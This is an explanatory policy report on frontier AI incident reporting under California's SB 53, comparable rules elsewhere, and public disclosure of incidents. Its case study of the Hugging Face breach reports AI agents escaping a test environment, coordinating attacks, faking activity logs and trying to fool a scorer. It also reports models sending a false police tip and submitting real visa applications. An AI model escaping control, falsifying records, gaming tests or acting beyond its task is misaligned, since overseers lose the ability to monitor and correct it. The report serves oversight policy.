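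A company that must publish what it learns about its own governance failings may decide not to look very hard for them. It might also use a competitor's weaker rules as an excuse not to improve its own. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could promise confidentiality to make companies more willing to cooperate. That might produce better reviews, but the public would have to take the results on trust.

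If a company won't answer all fifteen questions, the proposal prioritizes four: which worrying behaviors it monitors and how it will respond to them, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to the training pipeline human experts review. The last is the most useful for tracking a company over time. Suppose Tern's experts reviewed 90% of changes in March and 40% in September. Readers would know that Tern had either reduced oversight or come to trust automated checks. They would also need the accompanying description of methods, because the percentage includes changes that an expert approved after only ten seconds.

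Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. They prefer a standalone report to a section in a system card, because companies publish system cards only when they release something. When little has changed, the new report could mostly reaffirm the last one.

Nobody has tested this proposal. Charnock and colleagues did not ask a company to fill in the answers, and they did not estimate how much staff or money reporting would require. They expect the burden to be modest after the first report, since large developers already have much of the material. They acknowledge that outsiders can't easily confirm the answers without access to the models and the systems around them.

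### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

The largest companies already publish some facts about how they use AI in their own research. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff had seen an average fourfold productivity gain from using Mythos Preview. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers had used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Charnock and colleagues cite these public disclosures as evidence that companies can share such information safely.

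No law sets a common measure of how much a company relies on AI to build AI, so each company chooses what to count and does its own counting. Anthropic's figure is about people's productivity, while OpenAI's statement describes a task, so readers can't tell from them which company relies more on AI to build AI.

Even one company could truthfully publish very different numbers about the same model. Suppose programming takes up 40% of a Tern researcher's week, and Heron makes it four times as fast. Programming then takes 10% of a week and everything else still takes 60%, so the researcher finishes the same work in 70% of the time. Tern could report that Heron makes programming four times as fast, or that it makes research about 1.4 times as fast. It could also publish the share of its code that Heron writes, which might be 80% even if people still choose every experiment.

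Anthropic's fourfold gain also doesn't answer any of the fifteen questions. It roughly indicates how useful Mythos Preview was, but the gain could have come from engineers who checked every line or from agents that worked unsupervised all night. OpenAI's statement fits the question about tasks, though it covers only one task. OpenAI has disclosed more about safeguards and governance, publishing how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment and which teams handle the alarms.

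### Reporting computing power

California may eventually require a more uniform measure. On 18 November 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency published recommendations developed with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. One recommendation would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters, a nonprofit news outlet.

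The recommendation is part of a plan for handling recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Rob Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems that do AI research. The state could then cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Wiblin, a podcast host, strongly supports the plan and considers this its most important part.

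Computing power is easier to count than productivity, because companies already keep track of what their chips are doing. Classifying the purpose of that work is harder. Tern might label it data preparation when Heron writes practice problems for its successor, and maintenance when Heron looks for bugs in the training code. Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research in a way that companies can't avoid by relabeling their work. The list of privileged tasks would be a reasonable starting point, since it includes both of these jobs.

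It also matters whether companies report computing power as an amount or a share. Suppose Tern devotes 10% of its computing power to Heron's research and then triples its total. The share is still 10%, but Heron now has three times as much computing power. A report that gave only the share wouldn't reveal the increase, and a cap on the share wouldn't prevent it.

The averaging period also matters. Charnock and colleagues suggest averaging over the month before publication for their own question about computing. If a company reported every 90 days, this would leave about two months of each quarter unmeasured, and the company could schedule its heaviest internal work for those months. Averaging over the whole quarter would fix this with little extra work.

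The recommendation has no legal force. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) promises "transparency into automated AI R&D", which could mean a public report or another confidential filing. The difference matters because of concern that published figures might push rivals to speed up.

Legislators can introduce a bill from 7 December 2026. Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of both houses passed it as an urgent measure or the governor called a special session. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and emergency shutdowns. When he welcomed the recommendations, he did not mention the cap on AI systems doing AI research.

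## Which incidents must be reported, and to whom?

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The duty applies to every frontier developer, including those too small to need a frontier AI framework. It also covers models in testing or internal deployment, so a company may have to report on a model the public doesn't know about. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and probably excludes most of the AI incidents that made news in the summer of 2026.

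### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature listed four kinds of event, any one of which is enough:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
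- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Stolen weights and loss of control are reportable under their own categories if even one person is injured, but not if the only harm is financial, however large. Suppose Heron escapes Tern's control and destroys a bank's records, causing $900 million in losses. Nobody is hurt, and the loss is below the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk. Tern does not have to report this to the state unless Heron also deceived Tern in the way the statute describes.

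The clause on catastrophic risk is harder to interpret. Since catastrophic risk means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the natural reading is that it "materializes" only when harm on that scale occurs. Suppose Heron gives a customer expert help with a nerve agent, and the customer kills three people. Tern could argue that the risk of a mass killing never materialized. The state could reply that the risk was real and three people died from it. The statute doesn't settle the question, and none of the other clauses clearly covers the case.

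Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. Its exemption for tests makes sense, because developers regularly set up situations that tempt a model to deceive them, and the state would learn very little from a report on each one. The last condition is more troublesome, because the statute gives no measure of "materially increased" catastrophic risk and the developer makes the first judgment.

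SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines "critical safety incident" slightly more widely. In FindLaw's copy of that chapter, the clause on model weights also counts damage to property, and the definition applies to foundation models of any size. The chapter protects employees whose job is to deal with the risk of such incidents, so the wider definition may protect more people, but it doesn't add to what a company must report.

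### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

A developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. The statute doesn't define "discovering", and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies' lawyers to define it themselves. Suppose one of Tern's engineers notices strange network traffic on 1 September, a manager links it to Heron on the 10th, and the legal department decides on the 25th that the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The report could be due on 16 September, 25 September or 10 October, depending on which of these counts as discovery.

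If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Suppose Heron escapes Tern's control and starts changing the settings on a hospital's drug pumps, but nobody has been hurt yet. This isn't a "loss of control causing death or bodily injury", so SB 53 doesn't require Tern to call anyone unless Heron also deceived Tern. Any sensible company would call the hospital anyway, and other laws might require it to. But because the 24-hour rule usually applies only after someone has been hurt, it mostly helps to prevent further injuries.

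The state's reporting form must cover the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use. A developer that learns more later can choose to file an amended report, according to the codified text on Counsel Stack. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's.

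### Deadlines in New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York uses the same term as California and defines it in much the same way, according to a comparison by the accounting firm KPMG (2026). Illinois's act also follows California's closely. The main difference is how quickly incidents must be reported.

| | Ordinary deadline | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Who receives the report |
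|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours |
| Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours | The state's emergency agency, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours |

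California nearly adopted the shorter deadline first. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required incident reports within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports, which depend on the type of harm and run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

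| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, perhaps because a breach or power grid failure may still be spreading and a quick warning can limit it. It can also take time to work out whether a model contributed to someone's death.

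European reports must also be far more detailed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they include the chain of events, the people affected, the model's role, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Companies must update the authorities every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then file a final report within 60 days. They must also check press reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents they might have missed. California requires nothing comparable, so a developer there could send one short statement and never follow it up.

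### The Hugging Face breach

In June and July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents in what it believed was an isolated environment. The test used two models, one of them unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 of them found a message board where agents were leaving each other messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers. The agents got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

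Three weeks later, on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local's account doesn't include his reasoning, but the statute's text suggests most of it.

The clauses on model weights and loss of control don't fit, because nobody has reported a death or injury, although the first half of the loss-of-control clause describes the breach almost perfectly. The clause on catastrophic risk also partly fits. SB 53 lists two things the agents did, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading their developer's control, as ways a catastrophe could happen. But the harm came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

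It is harder to say whether the deception clause applies. METR's investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. The statute exempts incidents during an evaluation only if they involve deception and the test was "designed to elicit this behavior", although Mission Local describes the state's reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI's test measured hacking and was probably not designed to elicit faked logs, so the exception may not apply.

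The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and reasonable officials could disagree. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to do well on a test and caused modest damage. But agents that can break into another company and falsify the record of the break-in have shown two of the abilities that a catastrophic cyberattack would need. METR's findings came out in late August, after Snow had testified, so officials who take them into account might reach a different conclusion.

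A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the result, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a fair point about ordinary incidents, since the state's AI safety officials don't need to know if criminals trick an OpenAI employee into giving up a password. It's a weaker answer to the Hugging Face breach, in which the AI was the attacker. A law could easily require companies to report that kind of breach without also making them report every stolen password.

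The definition the Legislature enacted is narrower than the purpose it stated. In its findings, the Legislature said that timely reporting keeps authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in an analysis that the mechanism is for "severe or high-risk events". A swarm of agents that escapes and attacks a company is surely a high-risk event, even if it injures nobody.

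Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs that committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies had met its thresholds for an incident report. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". When a law requires so few reports, receiving none could mean either that nothing reportable happened or that companies aren't reporting.

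OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI. The Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event well and doesn't require an injury. But GovAI notes that the EU regime doesn't require an outside investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. A rival company with the same flaw in its test environment might therefore learn nothing from OpenAI's notification.

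### Widening the definition

GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, but says that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. The argument for including near misses is that they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. If Heron escapes its test environment five times and an engineer catches it each time, the five reports could reveal the flaw before a sixth escape.

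GovAI also wants laws to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. California's law already does so in principle, since its definition of an incident doesn't depend on where the model is running. But the amount of harm it requires limits which of these incidents count.

On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the reporting duty, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations of 18 November would extend disclosure to loss-of-control events such as the Hugging Face breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

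The main objection is that "loss of control" has no obvious lower limit. An agent that deletes a file without permission is, in a small way, out of control. A company that runs a million agents might see this thousands of times a day, and a state office that received a report on each would struggle to find the serious cases. The number of serious cases looks manageable for a state agency so far. CBS News reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". A legal duty to look for incidents would probably turn up many more.

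A wider duty could also discourage testing. Suppose Tern's testers tell Heron to break out of a sealed environment, and it succeeds. If Tern must report every success, it may test Heron less rigorously. A law could avoid most of this problem by exempting behavior that stays inside the test and requiring a report once the model affects a system the testers never meant it to touch. That rule would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach.

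The proposal has some unexpected support. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have publicly called for a stronger SB 53 since the breach, according to Mission Local. New York may be able to act without its legislature, because KPMG lists updating definitions among the tasks of the state's new office. The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also made recommendations on AI incidents in *Guardrails for growth*, published the same day as California's. The committee can't change the law, and the government normally has about two months to reply.

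### A 48-hour deadline

California's recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, CalMatters reports, making it shorter than New York's or Illinois's. The shorter deadline would matter most when other companies face the same danger. For example, if Heron found a new way out of a widely used test environment, Tern's rivals would want to know that week.

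But a company often knows very little after 48 hours. Tern might know that some agents had reached the internet, but not how many, what they did there, or whether they had stopped. An early report could be wrong, and the engineers writing it might also be trying to contain the incident. The European approach addresses this with a quick first report, regular updates and a final account. If California adopted the 48-hour deadline but left later amendments optional, it might get faster reports that are never completed.

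The new deadline would also make the meaning of "discovering" more important. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, well before the July attack. Starting the 48-hour clock at the first irregularity would produce many false alarms, but waiting until lawyers confirm a critical safety incident could delay the start by months. A workable rule might start the clock when the company has good reason to suspect an incident.

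A short deadline doesn't help when the company hasn't noticed the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and that the company didn't detect it until late September. Anthropic told the police in early October, so a 48-hour rule could have removed only the last few days of the delay.

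### Evidence, investigations and legal risk

Several of GovAI's other recommendations concern what happens after a report. Developers would have to preserve specified data, which investigators would need to reconstruct an incident. The faked logs at OpenAI show that agents must also be unable to edit this data. Complete records of what millions of agents did would take up a lot of storage and include a great deal of customers' private information, so a rule might sensibly require companies to keep full records for high-risk tests and shorter ones for everyday use.

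GovAI also calls for better attribution of agents, so that victims can find out whose agent attacked them. The agents that hijacked a German website in May were not publicly linked to OpenAI until Reuters reported the connection months later. A mandatory identifier would help trace agents that stray from their task but otherwise follow their instructions. It would help less with agents that try to hide, because an agent that can fake its logs might also remove its identifier.

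GovAI would require an independent investigation of incidents and near misses that are serious enough. Developers would then have to plan how to fix the failures, authorities would check that they had done so, and other companies would receive the lessons. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to accept OpenAI's limits on what they could examine, and a legal mandate could remove those limits. A company might reasonably worry about showing its security systems to outsiders and rivals. It could give investigators full access but share only the general lesson with the industry, such as which kind of test environment failed and how to repair it.

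The hardest problem is that an honest report can be used against the company that writes it. Joseph Hoefer writes in Tech Policy Press that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies have reason to fear this. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI over the breach, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. His complaint also cites OpenAI's own disclosure that internally deployed agents could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

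GovAI proposes piloting safe harbors, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. However, a company might behave recklessly, report promptly and escape the penalty. A narrower safe harbor would stop authorities from using the report itself as evidence, but let them prove the same facts from other records. It could also exclude gross negligence. Companies might want more protection than this, but people harmed by an incident could still sue.

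### Incidents beyond frontier models

None of these fixes would cover models below the 10^26 threshold. J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang, writing for Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that this is the wrong cutoff because training computation can't account for what an agent can do in the world. They would judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, where it operates and which tools it can use.

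In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. This worm changed its strategy as it spread. A model small enough to run on an ordinary computer is very unlikely to meet California's threshold of 10^26 training operations. If someone released such a worm, no frontier developer would have to report it to the state.

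Open models create a second difficulty. When Tern runs Heron on its own servers, it can see what Heron does. If Tern published the weights instead, anyone could run a copy, and Tern might never hear about an accident. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole deployment supply chain, which could include the companies that build agents from a model and the businesses that use those agents.

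In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature says it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but accepts that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. SB 53 currently encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents that involve their smaller models. Extending the reporting duty to everyone who deploys an agent would cover thousands of businesses, many without the staff to investigate what went wrong. For example, a dentist shouldn't have to file a root-cause analysis because a scheduling agent emailed the wrong patient.

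Matias and Zhang partly address this by proposing infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. They also call for common standards, without which reports from different companies would be hard to compare. They warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimize the problem. This warning applies to frontier models too. If they are right, investigators shouldn't rely on a model's own explanation of an incident.

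A sensible first step might be to cover agents that can spend money, change software or control equipment without a person's approval, whatever the size of the model. That would include a computer worm and exclude most small businesses. Lawmakers would also have to define those powers carefully, which is harder than choosing a threshold for the number of computing operations.

### The federal position

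The federal government began building its own reporting system in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had mistakenly submitted visa applications to the State Department. The company had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August, Hoefer reports, and Anthropic told the government about them itself. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

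The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. This is stricter than any state's deadline, but it's unclear what happens to a company that waits, since the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law and Hoefer describes no penalty.

At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, in charge of designing a process for companies to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. As of early November, Hoefer described the government as still building this process, so the demand for disclosure came before there was a settled way to meet it.

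The day after that meeting, the federal standards body, NIST, and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. They define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and, in doing so, breaks through the rules or safeguards its operator relies on to confine it to the task or keep people in charge. An incident can meet this definition even if it affects nobody outside the company.

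The Hugging Face breach would easily qualify under the federal definition, and the visa applications probably would too, though they fall far short of California's threshold. The definition also partly addresses the worry about trivial reports. Uninstructed actions must be "significant" and must compromise a control, so an agent misspelling a customer's name would not count.

The guidance distinguishes control incidents from conventional cyberattacks by the AI system's role. An event is a control incident if the AI system is the source of the problem and a cybersecurity incident if a computer system or its information is the target, so one event can be both. If an outsider uses hidden instructions in a web page to trick a model into misbehaving, the guidance doesn't treat the resulting actions as primarily a control incident. This keeps the category focused on models that cross a boundary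 on their own, although an investigator may need the full logs to tell the difference.

The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Companies can share information about control incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The guidance recommends that they preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. These recommendations are much closer to GovAI's list than to California's four-item form, but they are voluntary.

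SB 53 could make such guidance binding, because it lets developers choose to follow a designated federal standard. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a guidance document that aims to address catastrophic risk and sets reporting standards at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that chose to follow the document would violate California law if it failed to meet the document's standards. It is uncertain whether the new practices would qualify, because they are voluntary advice on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation, while SB 53 also covers incidents after release.

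## How much can a report tell beyond aggregate figures?

After a company reports an incident, the public could see anything from a single number to every log the company kept. California has chosen to release something close to a single number.

### Five levels of detail

The state could choose among five levels of detail when telling the public about the September incident in which Heron deceived the staff who monitor it.

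| Level | What the public would read | What a reader could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Total | "The office reviewed four incidents this year" | Whether companies are reporting anything |
| Totals by type | "Three involved deception and one involved loss of control" | Which kind of reported failure is most common |
| Anonymized summary | "A model in internal use edited the logs that its developer relied on to monitor it" | What went wrong, and whether another company might have the same weakness |
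| Case-level account with redactions | The names Tern and Heron, the dates, the sequence of events and Tern's response, without the exact method Heron used | Who was responsible, how long they took to notice, and what they changed |
| Full record | Heron's logs and instructions, and the messages between Tern's staff | Whether Tern's account is accurate and complete |

A report gains the most usefulness when it goes from giving only totals to describing a single case. An engineer at a rival company has nothing to fix after reading that three models deceived their developers, but if she reads that a model edited its own logs, she can check right away whether her company's agents have permission to do the same.

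She doesn't need to know that the model was Heron, but a hospital deciding whether to buy Heron does. The full record is for people who don't want to rely on Tern's word, or who have questions Tern didn't think to answer.

### California's annual report

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. "Aggregated" seems to rule out even an anonymized summary of one incident, leaving only totals, overall and by type. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

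The first report is due on 1 January 2027. The statute requires it to go to the Legislature and the Governor but doesn't mention publication. The public should still be able to read it, because its entry in California's online list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a column for a link to each year's report.

The office could make its totals fairly informative. Its reporting form has fields for why an incident qualifies and whether it was associated with internal use, so the office could publish how many incidents fell into each legal category and how many were associated with internal use.

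A report couldn't go much beyond aggregate figures even if the Legislature dropped the anonymity rule, because the state may have only a paragraph about an incident that took engineers weeks to reconstruct. To give the public a fuller account, the law would first have to require companies to give one to the state.

### How 40 events become 3.6 reports

A total is also hard to interpret. Suppose that frontier models escape control or deceive their developers 40 times in a year. The companies detect half of these events, which makes 20. A fifth of those meet the legal definition of a critical safety incident, which makes 4. The companies report nine-tenths of those:

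40 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 3.6

The figure of 3.6 reports is an average over many such years, so in any one year the state might count three or four.

Now suppose the companies install better monitoring and detect 90% of events, while the models behave exactly as before:

40 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 6.48

The reported total has risen by 80%, from 20 to 36, but the actual number of events is still 40. If anything, the public is a little safer, because the companies can now respond to more of them. A newspaper might still conclude from the reported total that AI is becoming much more dangerous.

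The total can also stay the same while the situation gets worse. If the number of events doubles to 80 and companies detect only a quarter of them, the average is still 3.6 reports. A reader who knew only that companies detect between a quarter and nine-tenths of events could infer from 3.6 reports that there were anywhere from 22 to 80 events.

Publishing the number at each stage would help. If the companies reported detecting 20 events one year and 36 the next, readers would at least know to ask whether the monitoring had changed. The detection rate is harder to measure, because companies can't count the events they missed. A company could estimate it by staging 50 harmless escapes and counting how many trigger an alarm, though a real escape may be harder to detect if the model conceals it.

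The calculation unrealistically treats all events as equally easy to detect. Developers will probably hear about most deaths, so a count of deaths should be fairly reliable. A count of deceptions is much less reliable, because developers miss the deceptions that succeed.

### Five developers and three incidents

The state could offer more than totals by describing each incident without naming the company. This works badly when the law covers very few companies.

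Suppose a yearly report covers five developers and describes three incidents in a sentence or two each. According to one entry, a model used for chip design deceived its monitors, and the developer then shut it down for a month. If only two of the five use their models for chip design, and only one of those had a model offline for a month that year, readers who know this can identify the company.

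If each yes-or-no fact rules out about half the candidates, two or three facts are enough to identify one company among five, while identifying one hospital among 500 would take about nine. Confidential reporting in aviation also benefits from large numbers, because many thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft. A summary can therefore include the type of plane and the phase of flight without identifying anyone.

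Rival developers and journalists also know things that aren't in the summary. Each developer can rule itself out, which leaves four candidates. Three of California's four categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the press will often have covered these incidents already. Anonymity would conceal the most about incidents in the fourth category, deception, because nobody outside the company may have witnessed them.

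The office could protect the company by removing the details that identify it, but the entry would then read "A model deceived its developer", which is no more informative than a count of incidents by type. Combining several years wouldn't help much either, because it adds incidents without adding developers.

Anonymity also harms companies that did nothing wrong. With three incidents among five developers, at least two developers had none, but their customers can't tell which ones unless the report names the developers that had incidents.

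### What the public learned about the Hugging Face breach

California's annual report may never include the Hugging Face breach, because officials decided it fell below the reporting threshold. Most of what the public knows about it comes from voluntarily published case-level accounts.

The early accounts were short. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous system of agents had broken in. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI identified its own models as responsible on 21 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis. Forlini compares the two in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports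 on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's report is most useful as a record of missed warnings. On 8 May, during training, an agent that couldn't reach the files it needed tried to break through the server that supplied agents with software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note on that server asking for a missing file, and other agents began leaving notes too. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team saw agents using the server as a message board.

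On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the server crashed under the agents' activity, and OpenAI discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control over it. The company took the server offline, made repairs, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day.

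OpenAI therefore had several alarms before the attack, and people looked into them. According to its report, the significance of the message board was "not apparent" in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response. Other developers can learn from this account, but could not have learned from a total, that better alarms won't be enough if the people who answer them can't recognize a serious case or don't pass it on.

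A total would also have required someone to decide what counts as one incident. OpenAI's report describes agents reaching the internet in May, taking over the package server in June, breaking into Hugging Face in July, and gaining control of part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure on 19 July. An official could reasonably count these as one incident or four.

The outside investigators also found that about 700 agents were responsible for the attack. People had previously believed it was one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

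*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also found that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many people had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up their main message board. They believed that the scorer would read their logs and fail them for cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

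Knowing why agents cheat helps developers prevent it. In this case, the evidence suggests that the test itself was the cause. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22%, Forlini reports. Removing impossible tasks from tests may remove much of the temptation to cheat. A company that thought its agents were after the answers might instead lock the answers away more securely, which would not have prevented the cheating here.

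### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the logs the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore did not cover the warnings in May or the takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. OpenAI's account is the public's only source on those events. Wijk and colleagues did not see that account before publication and had no mandate to check it.

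The two sides also agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test contributed to their behavior. OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how well OpenAI investigated and repaired it. It also excluded whether the breach was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behavior.

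Readers can therefore learn a lot about what the agents did but little about what OpenAI's staff should have done, so the findings are more useful to engineers than to regulators. The limits may have been partly practical, since OpenAI's own investigation was still under way and the investigators initially planned to spend only two days on site. But a company that chooses the questions can steer even an honest investigation away from its own mistakes.

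OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except a general description of the terms. For example, it allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, to protect intellectual property. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. This statement is a better safeguard than the explanatory note SB 53 requires, because the people vouching for the redactions don't work for the company and have seen what it removed.

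Their independence had limits too. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. They also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Even with full access, the investigators had more material than they could read in six days. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 agent logs, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it all, though Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

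They also misread some evidence at first. They thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. If OpenAI had posted everything online, most readers would not have understood it. The full record is valuable mainly because a few skilled people can use it to check a shorter account.

OpenAI's report leaves out some details that an outsider might want. It calls one affected service "Organization 1". Forlini notes that the report doesn't include the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, any code, or the real messages OpenAI's staff had shown at a conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's account, published on 29 July, is a little shorter but includes lines of code and evidence from its systems.

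### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The nearest working model for mandatory case-level reporting is a federal system for vehicle crashes. Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report certain crashes involving automation. The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and systems that steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. A crash can qualify if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days of learning about them.

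NHTSA publishes the crash reports monthly in a file that anyone can download. Each entry includes the company, the make and model of the vehicle, the month, the type of road, what the vehicle hit, and often a description of what happened, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The agency removes personal information, including the exact day and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number. It adds codes that help readers see when two reports concern the same crash or the same vehicle.

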